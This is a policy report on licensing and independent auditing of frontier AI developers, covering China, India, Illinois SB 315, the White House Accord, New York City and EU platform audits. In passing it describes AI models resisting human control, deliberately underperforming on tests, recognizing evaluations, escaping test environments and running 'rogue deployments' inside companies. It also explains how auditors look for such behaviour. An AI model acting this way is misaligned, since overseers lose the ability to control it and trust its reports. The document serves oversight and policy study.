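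The episode shows that a government can get a closed model withdrawn within hours, and that CAISI can complete another round of tests in about two weeks if the developer helps. It can't show whether the restrictions prevented any attacks, and it provides little evidence about open models, which the framework doesn't cover. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments of chips with serial numbers. Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint in June, but there is no equivalent for a model whose weights anyone can download.

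### China's security assessment and filing

China has the longest-running permission system for generative AI. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use. Article 17 requires providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if their service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, as almost any general chatbot could.

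The process works much more like licensing than registration, although the Chinese term means filing for the record. The provider applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The application includes a security self-assessment, the terms of service, the rules workers followed in labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Provincial and then national officials review the file and can test the model. The service can launch once it has a filing number. Products that only connect to a model that has already completed this process go through a simpler local registration.

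A technical document of February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets out what the self-assessment must find. Much of it later became a national standard, which took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document includes these minimums:

| What the provider checks | Smallest sample | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
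| Answers to questions covering 31 listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Ordinary questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test keeps a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything. The 31 risks include undermining the political system, discrimination, violations of business ethics and infringement of privacy or copyright.

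The regulator announced that 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year. Another 105 products had registered locally because they used models already on file. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing. The regulator lists the services that pass but not those that fail or give up, so the pass rate can't be calculated from these figures.

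China's experience suggests that a government can write usable standards for general-purpose models and review large numbers of them. Chinese developers have also come within months of the American frontier under this system. But their progress is weak evidence about how much licensing would hold back frontier developers, because China's rules do not require permission to train a model or to use it inside a company.

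China's system is even weaker evidence that a license can control catastrophic risk. Its 90 percent standard allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. That may be tolerable for rude or biased remarks, but not for working instructions for a biological weapon. China could set exact numbers partly because it was regulating what chatbots say, which people can judge by reading the answers. Many of its political tests would also violate the First Amendment if the US government imposed them.

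### India's advisory of March 2024

India tried to require permission for some AI releases without building a system to grant it. On March 1, 2024, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent online platforms an advisory telling them to get the government's "explicit permission" before making "under-tested" or unreliable AI models available to Indian users. It also told them to label the models' output as possibly unreliable and report back to the ministry within 15 days. The advisory came about a week after Google's Gemini chatbot angered officials with an answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

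The advisory did not define "under-tested", and it had no application form, criteria or deadline for decisions. All language models make mistakes, so a cautious company could have concluded that it needed permission for any of them. Startup founders and investors objected immediately. On March 4 the deputy minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the rule was for large platforms and not startups, but the text contained no such exemption. He described permission as a kind of insurance for companies that users might otherwise sue.

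The legal basis was doubtful too. The ministry relied on India's Information Technology Act of 2000 and on 2021 rules about platforms' responsibility for what users post, neither of which sets up a licensing system for AI models. On March 15 it replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and the 15-day report.

India's ministry withdrew its permission rule after two weeks, which shows how quickly such a rule can fail when companies don't know whether it covers them or how to comply. The case doesn't show how a license with clear criteria would have worked, because the ministry had not yet built a process for handling applications. The revised advisory kept the labeling requirement, which companies could meet without waiting for official approval.

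## How an independent audit of an AI developer would work

US officials who reviewed new models in 2026 kept their criteria secret, so outsiders could not tell what a model had to do to pass. An independent auditor would state its criteria, publish a conclusion, and say how much confidence the conclusion deserves. The most detailed plan for such audits is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Several of its 48 authors work at METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test frontier models, or at other groups that might carry out audits, so they have a professional interest in the idea. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that nobody had yet done a full audit of the kind it describes. The plan is for developers that keep their models' weights private, and only part of it applies to open models.

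### Agreeing on the scope

An audit starts with a contract that sets its scope and says what each side must do. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud or help with biological weapons;
- unintended behavior, such as an AI agent permanently deleting important files or resisting human control;
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model's weights or of customers' data;
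- emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

This list is broader than the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, which leaves out the social harms. The paper compared its list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents, and the list covered every incident that involved frontier AI and did serious harm. That is some evidence that the list is complete, though past incidents can't show whether it covers disasters that haven't happened yet. The list omits slow changes to society, such as people losing skills by relying on AI, because an auditor could rarely trace these to one company's conduct.

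A single audit could cover much less, such as biological misuse of one model. The report would then have to list what the auditor left out and why, including any refusal of access. Auditors also need to be free to widen the scope as they work, because a company could otherwise keep them away from a problem by defining the audit narrowly.

### Three questions an audit can answer

An auditor can check whether a developer's statements are true, whether the developer follows its own frontier AI framework, and whether that framework is good enough. A company can do well on the first two and badly on the last. For example, a framework might promise to test each model for cyberattack skills and "consider" the results before release. The company tests a model, finds it dangerous, discusses the result for an hour, releases the model anyway, and describes all of this accurately. Its statements are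 true and it followed its framework, but the framework did not prevent the release of a dangerous model.

An auditor can use dated records to check whether a company's statement is true. To judge whether the company followed its framework, the auditor also needs the framework to be clearly worded. To judge the framework itself, the auditor needs a standard from outside the company, and Brundage and colleagues find no accepted, detailed criteria for frontier AI. They note that existing laws mostly require companies to have a safety policy without setting a standard for how good it must be.

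Some partial standards exist. METR (2025) helped write two of them, STREAM and AEF-1. STREAM lists what companies should disclose to show that their tests for chemical and biological dangers were rigorous. AEF-1 covers outside evaluators' independence, access and transparency. An auditor could use these standards to judge how a company ran and reported its tests, but they don't specify how much risk is acceptable.

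Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. These gaps are a serious problem for judging whether a framework is good enough, but much less of a problem for checking facts, because an auditor can find out whether a test took place without knowing what score is safe. A frontier auditor could also use the well-established audits that exist for ordinary computer security.

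Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors write down their questions, their measures and what counts as a pass before they see any data, as drug companies choose a trial's endpoint in advance. The auditor should choose the methods. If it only repeats tests the company selected, it may confirm the results without noticing that the tests were too easy.

### Why auditors would examine the whole company

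An auditor can be right about one model and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it happens. A developer may have a public chatbot with strong safeguards and a riskier internal version that can use more of the company's systems. It may relax a filter or connect a model to a new tool after the audit. Or a user may split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests, each of which the model answers safely.

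A company may protect its public service well but leave the servers that store its model's weights exposed. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the filters the auditor had tested. At least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen.

The plan therefore has auditors examine a company's models and software, its computing hardware and its decision-making. Hardware records matter because even an undisclosed training run uses chips. The cluster in the licensing example, which performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second, could perform about 1.26 × 10^27 operations in a year. If the company's records accounted for 90 percent of that, the missing 10 percent would be enough to train a model above the usual threshold of 10^26 operations.

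Auditors would study how a developer makes decisions partly to learn how far to trust the rest of the evidence. A safety report is less credible if its writers would have lost a bonus by delaying the launch. But a company-wide audit costs more than testing a model, and much of it depends on judgment. Two auditors are more likely to agree on a test score than on whether a company has a culture of cutting corners.

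### The four assurance levels

An audit based on three weeks of testing can't support as confident a conclusion as one based on three years inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know which kind of audit they are looking at. The level describes confidence in the conclusion, not the safety of the company, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

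| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor still assumes | When feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, its written reasoning, and a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely accurate | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, computing records, and staff in several departments | The samples are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
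| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their weights, training data, and any process or decision | The monitoring equipment works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all relevant computing, plus surprise inspections | Nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 |

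An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. An AAL-2 audit can also reveal sloppy work or cherry-picked results. Neither is likely to catch a company determined to lie. AAL-3 should catch most concealment. AAL-4 borrows from arms treaty verification and is intended for uses such as checking an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

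Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the time, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. The table's dates for those two levels depend on large investments beginning soon.

The main obstacle is proving that the company has disclosed everything. An auditor can check every document it receives and still not know about a model the company never mentioned. Someone could also switch off a safeguard in a moment or carry a model's weights out of a data center on a USB stick. Researchers are working on cryptographic methods that would show what a group of chips was used to train. A simpler measure is to pay employees who report hidden computing.

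The paper offers a very uncertain guess that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small next to a $1 billion training run, but they could matter to a new company.

### What auditors need to see

Anyone can test a released model through its public interface, but a filter may block harmful answers that the model is able to give. The auditor therefore needs to test a version without filters, which also shows what a thief could do with stolen weights. Models that the company uses only in-house are not available through the public interface.

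According to Brundage and colleagues, companies sometimes update a model during a test, or switch to a weaker version when their servers are busy, without telling the testers. Low request limits can also make thorough testing impossible.

Deeper access resolves some of these doubts. With partial access, often called gray-box access, an auditor might read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) or see the probabilities it assigned to different words. Full, or white-box, access includes the weights and the activity inside the model as it works. Researchers can examine these for signs that the model recognized a test or deliberately did badly. They may also want to fine-tune the model to see how easily someone could bring out a dangerous ability.

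Other evidence comes from the company's files. Training records can show whether the test questions were in the training data, the problem Marcus raised at the Senate hearing. Logs can show that a company ran ten tests and reported only the best seven. Incident reports, computing records and meeting minutes help the auditor work out what managers knew when they made a decision.

Staff interviews help auditors interpret the documents. A release checklist may carry the right signature, but the employee who signed it might tell an auditor that she had ten minutes to read 200 pages. She is more likely to say so if her managers cannot find out that she did.

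Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an unfavorable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. Without that rule, a company would often benefit from withholding a damaging record.

### Keeping secrets

Developers have real reasons to limit what they share. The weights of a leading model are very valuable to a competitor or a foreign government, and detailed results from biological tests could help someone build a weapon. An auditor that works for several developers could also pass ideas from one to another, even unintentionally.

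Auditors could work in the company's offices on its monitored computers, so that sensitive information stays in the building. They could also divide the work so that no one person sees everything. Companies considering a merger already use "clean teams", which study the other side's confidential data but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

Auditors need to keep their test questions private, because a developer that sees them can train its model to answer them. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to look at, keep or train on an auditor's questions without permission. An auditor can also plant distinctive text among the questions and check later whether a new model has learned it.

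Two technologies could protect both the developer and the auditor. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a chip that runs a program without letting the computer's owner see inside. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that uses enclaves for confidential evaluations, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, but they still need too much computation to be practical for frontier models.

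An auditor that holds several companies' secrets is also a target for attackers. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and its researchers discuss unreleased models only by code names. Even so, METR reports that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March, and that others tried in May to reach internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

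### From findings to a published opinion

After gathering evidence, the auditor drafts its findings and shows them to the company. The company may correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and object to the reasoning. Brundage and colleagues want this review to happen at fixed points, with the auditor recording each objection and the response to it. The company should not be able to bargain over the conclusion. An arbitrator would settle disputes that the two sides could not resolve themselves.

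The company could also fix a fault before the report comes out, which is good for safety but may make the company look better than it was. For example, readers told only that "the filter works" would not know that it failed in March and worked after repairs in April.

The final report should state the scope, the assurance level, the conclusions, the reasons for them and any recommended repairs. The company's board, its senior executives and sometimes a regulator would get the full report. The public would get a shorter or redacted version, with the auditor's statement that it is a fair summary, because readers can't judge the missing parts. METR (2026) did something similar in March, when it read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and commented publicly on the redactions.

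An auditor's opinion should expire when the facts behind it change. Each opinion would name the model version, its safety settings and how the company offers it. An opinion about a chatbot with a biology filter, for example, would lapse if the company removed the filter for some customers. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors return once or twice a year to review things that change slowly, such as management, and also after a major training run, release or serious incident. Software would monitor for changes between visits.

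There is no agreement on how much a model can change before an audit opinion on it stops being valid. Developers adjust their models constantly, so an auditor that restarted after every adjustment would never finish. An auditor that ignored small changes could miss several that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

### An example: testing for help with biological weapons

Suppose a developer announces, "We tested our new model for help with biological weapons before internal use, and it stayed below our high-risk level." The company says it finished the tests on April 20 and opened the model to its staff on May 4. The table shows how an auditor might check these claims at the two lower levels. The details are invented, but the methods follow the plan by Brundage and colleagues.

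| Question | AAL-1 | AAL-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tests come before internal use? | Read the test report and get a written statement of the dates | Compare test logs with records of when employees first used the model |
| Did the company test the same model its staff used? | Rely on the company's word | Compare statistical patterns in the two models' answers |
| Did it report all the results? | Look for contradictions between documents | Examine a sample of the original logs and repeat some tests |
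| Were the tests hard enough? | Put private questions to the model with its filters off | Have biology experts attack the model for longer, and look for signs that it held back |
| Who approved internal use? | Interview key managers | Read the approval records and interview staff in several departments |

After three weeks, the AAL-1 auditor might write that it found no evidence that the model gives beginners substantial help with biological weapons. It could add that, according to the company, testing ended two weeks before internal use. A careful report would make clear that the first statement rests on the auditor's own work, while the second only repeats what the company said.

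The AAL-2 auditor finds from the access records that 40 engineers began using the model on April 12, eight days before the tests were finished. The company replies that its framework defines internal use as making a model available to all staff, which happened on May 4. By that definition, the company followed its framework, but its public statement was misleading because most readers would count use by 40 engineers as internal use. The framework is also too weak, since it lets dozens of people work with a model before testing is finished.

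Checking only a sample of the logs limits what the auditor can conclude about the test results. Suppose the company has logs from 200 test runs and has altered 5 of them to hide bad results. An auditor that picks 20 logs at random has only about a 41 percent chance of including at least one altered log. To have a 95 percent chance, it would need to check 90. It would also have to recognize that a log had been altered, perhaps by repeating the test.

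More sampling would not help if the engineers had used a copy of the model on computers missing from the company's records. To discover this, auditors would need the complete accounting of computing power planned for AAL-3, or an employee willing to report it.

### What outside assessors did in 2025 and 2026

Outside testing grew quickly in these two years, but most of it examined models rather than companies. METR's list of its work in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, all done in partnership with the developers. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. An auditor at AAL-1 would rely on company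 statements in much the same way, but at AAL-2 it would have to verify most of them.

Apollo Research focused on whether models deceive people. CAISI and its British counterpart tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed, which is good evidence that outside testing can be useful. But as of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no pilot that had gone beyond testing models through an interface, testing models without safeguards, reading some chains of thought and limited documents, receiving private statements from the company, and interviewing a single staff member. They estimate that only a few hundred people outside the companies worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI safety.

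They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's first sabotage risk report among the earliest AAL-1 audits, but concede that some other professions would not call work at that level an audit.

METR then assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against efforts to stop it.

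METR's pilot came closer to an audit because it looked at how companies used AI as well as what the models could do, and because the companies had no right to approve the final report. But before approving the use of its private information, any company could have dropped out without the public knowing. METR says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor central to its assessment, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It also says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

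Anthropic has since allowed the closest examination of a single company, and the difference between the public and private versions of one of its statements shows why access to private documents matters. In August 2026 it told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company was less certain and considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

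What METR could see and say varied between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. For an earlier report on automated research, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. This let readers see the criticism as it stood before the company responded.

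From August to October, METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR examined employee surveys and data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 people. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast depending on the analysis.

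METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. The study's length and number of interviews resemble those of an AAL-2 audit. But METR did not have unrestricted access, and it studied the pace of research, not whether Anthropic's safeguards worked or whether the company kept its promises.

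Anthropic announced a further step on October 15. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team has begun to receive employee-like access, and that the company is also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff have company equipment and desks, but Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

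Brundage and colleagues had suggested embedding auditors in this way, as US regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. Bank and nuclear inspectors enforce written rules, and the company can't send them away. METR's team is at Anthropic by invitation and still has no agreed standard to audit the company against.

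## Audit requirements so far and what they have produced

Illinois is the first US state to require audits of frontier developers. Under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, the largest developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Nobody has yet done an audit under the law, so the evidence on how compulsory audits work comes from older rules for hiring software and online platforms.

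### What Illinois SB 315 requires

Illinois legislators approved the bill by votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Its audit requirement covers large frontier developers, which Illinois defines by the same computation and revenue thresholds as California. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

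Law firms describe the scope of the Illinois audit differently. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes an audit of the developer's compliance with the Act's obligations. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) limits the audit to the section on safety frameworks, and the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, supports that reading. That section also covers transparency reports, regular reports to the state summarizing risks from internal use, and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Other sections cover reporting serious incidents within 72 hours and protecting whistleblowers. An auditor might find an unreported incident, because the framework has to explain how the company responds to incidents, but the Act does not require an audit of the incident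 reports themselves.

The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough. The Act lists ten topics for the framework, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects unreleased weights. The developer chooses the thresholds and protections, so a developer that sets its danger threshold very high could pass the audit easily.

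The Act doesn't define "substantially". Suppose a company's framework promises four safety tests on every new model before employees use it, and the company finishes 23 of the 24 tests for its six new models on time. One auditor could report substantial compliance because 96 percent of the tests were on time. Another could reasonably disagree if the late test was the biological weapons test on the most capable model.

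Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to a detailed body of rules. An auditor of a frontier AI developer could borrow the rules about planning the work and checking evidence, but those rules would not help it decide whether 1,000 attempts to misuse a model are enough.

An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that hires such experts could therefore qualify. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on its findings. The Act does not set up a licensing system for auditors.

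The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor without notes would have trouble defending a finding that the company disputed. The Act doesn't mention testing the models or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that it needs both to tell whether the company followed its framework, and the company could reply that it only has to provide materials.

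### What the public and the state will see

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself. It may remove whatever it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

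The law gives state officials only a redacted version of the audit report. Even if they ask for access, they get the report "with redactions". The law firm DLA Piper also finds no explicit right to an unredacted copy. Summaries of the law don't always make this clear. Cooley, another law firm, writes that the developer must provide "the audit report" to the state.

Another clause exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public-records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes. A company might volunteer it, or the attorney general might get it through a lawsuit. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so the report should still exist if a court asks for it. But officials would have to suspect a violation before suing, and the company may have removed the passages most likely to make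 them suspicious.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit, publishing a false statement and breaking the company's own framework. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest the audit rule can apply to, the maximum first fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. That fine is also about what Brundage and colleagues guess an AAL-2 audit would cost. A company that cared only about money might therefore skip the first audit, though the larger fines for repeat violations and the bad publicity make this unattractive.

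The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A developer must "annually retain" an auditor from January 2028, but the 30 days start only when the report arrives. An audit that began that month and took most of a year would not produce anything public until 2029.

A federal rule could eventually replace the state's audit. Illinois will let developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead if it requires independent audits and incident reports at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that then failed to meet the federal standard would also violate the Illinois Act.

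### California, New York and the European code

The audit requirement is the main difference between Illinois's frontier AI law and those of the other two states that have one. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in all three laws as nearly identical. It also reports that OpenAI has endorsed this approach as the basis for a national standard and calls this "reverse federalism".

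California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, and to state in each transparency report how much they were involved. A developer that used no assessors could comply by saying so. SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 bill, would have required yearly audits.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also lacks an audit requirement. An early version of the bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but New York removed that clause from the final law. The Illinois law shows that audit requirements were politically possible in 2026, though nobody knows yet how much audits will add to the disclosures that all three states require.

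The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks for outside evaluations, which are narrower than audits. Companies can voluntarily use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test those models for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

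A company can skip the outside tests if its model is about as safe as one that has already been fully assessed. It can also skip them if it looked for qualified evaluators early on, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is sensible while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it gives a developer less reason to offer them good terms, because the developer can proceed if its search fails. After release, companies that signed the code must give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Illinois does not clearly guarantee this much access. But the code's evaluators don't have to check whether the company kept its promises, which is an Illinois auditor's main task.

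### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, has the earliest deadlines of any of these schemes. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight that each company should have:

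- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company acts on them.

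The controls should cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into other systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

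Companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will apply. An auditor hired in December could easily help write those standards and then judge the company against them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about a similar conflict, in which a firm assesses controls it helped design. Desai mainly criticizes the accord for not defining who may audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could then keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

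The phrase "auditor or evaluator" allows an even wider range of reviews. A company could hire a laboratory to spend two weeks attacking one model's safeguards, or an accounting firm to spend a year studying the company's decision-making. The laboratory would learn little about management, and the accounting firm might not notice weak safeguards.

The published commitments do not name any auditors, or say whether Anthropic's existing arrangements with outside evaluators would count.

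Breaking the accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way of enforcing it. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might be sued for deceiving customers or investors, but one that openly missed the deadline would mainly risk embarrassment. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was only a start, and according to its text, some of the measures may eventually belong in law.

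The accord could still produce useful information sooner than the Illinois requirement does. If the companies meet their December deadline, they will have had auditors for a year before the state's requirement begins. The auditors could use that time to test methods and learn what access they need. But the accord probably can't replace the Illinois audit, because none of its four layers requires companies to report incidents to the government.

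### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has the longest record of compulsory AI audits in the United States. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

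The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of them. The ratio is the share of a group that the tool selects, divided by the share for the group it selects most often. If a tool advances 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Federal agencies that enforce employment discrimination law have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 doesn't set a passing score, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating that law, though it might still be breaking other laws against discrimination.

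Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, less than 5 percent, and notices from 13.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and the city's rules read this narrowly, counting a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions from other evidence. An employer that says its recruiters give more weight to interviews can decide that the law doesn't apply, without telling anyone. A missing report could therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, has decided its tool is exempt, or is ignoring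 the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. That could mean the tools were fair, but employers with bad results also had the most to gain from deciding they were exempt. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools and 30 get a ratio below 0.8. If all 70 with good results publish them, but only 3 of the other 30 do, 96 percent of the published audits will show a ratio of at least 0.8, even though 30 percent of the tools fell below it.

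For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed people who worked with the law and concluded that it had failed to create an effective system of audits. Auditors had trouble getting data from employers and software vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Lobbying had also helped narrow the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt.

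In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The city's consumer and worker protection department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The state's reviewers examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department depended mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Three-quarters of the reviewers' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software did not reach the right place.

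Complaints are a poor way to enforce this kind of rule because a rejected applicant usually doesn't know that software played a part in the decision, and is even less likely to know that the employer should have published an audit. Fines start at no more than $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so the total could grow large if someone notices the problem.

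### Europe's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act requires far more thorough audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission names each service covered, so Facebook can't avoid an audit by deciding that it is not a large platform. Auditors check nearly all of a platform's duties under the Act, from handling complaints to reducing "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections.

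The first group of 19 services had to undergo audits in 2024, and most of the reports came out that November. Accounting and consulting firms did much of the work. EY audited Meta's platforms, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, which specializes in assessing algorithms.

The auditor's conclusion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Auditors usually found that a platform met many of its duties and failed some, and they gave several platforms a negative opinion overall. A platform that gets a bad result must explain within a month how it will fix the problem or why it won't follow the auditor's advice.

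The overall opinions are hard to interpret because one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative, so a platform that failed one minor duty gets the same result as one that failed twenty important ones. Illinois has the opposite problem, since "substantially complied" could hide a serious failure among many small successes. In both cases, readers have to look at the individual findings.

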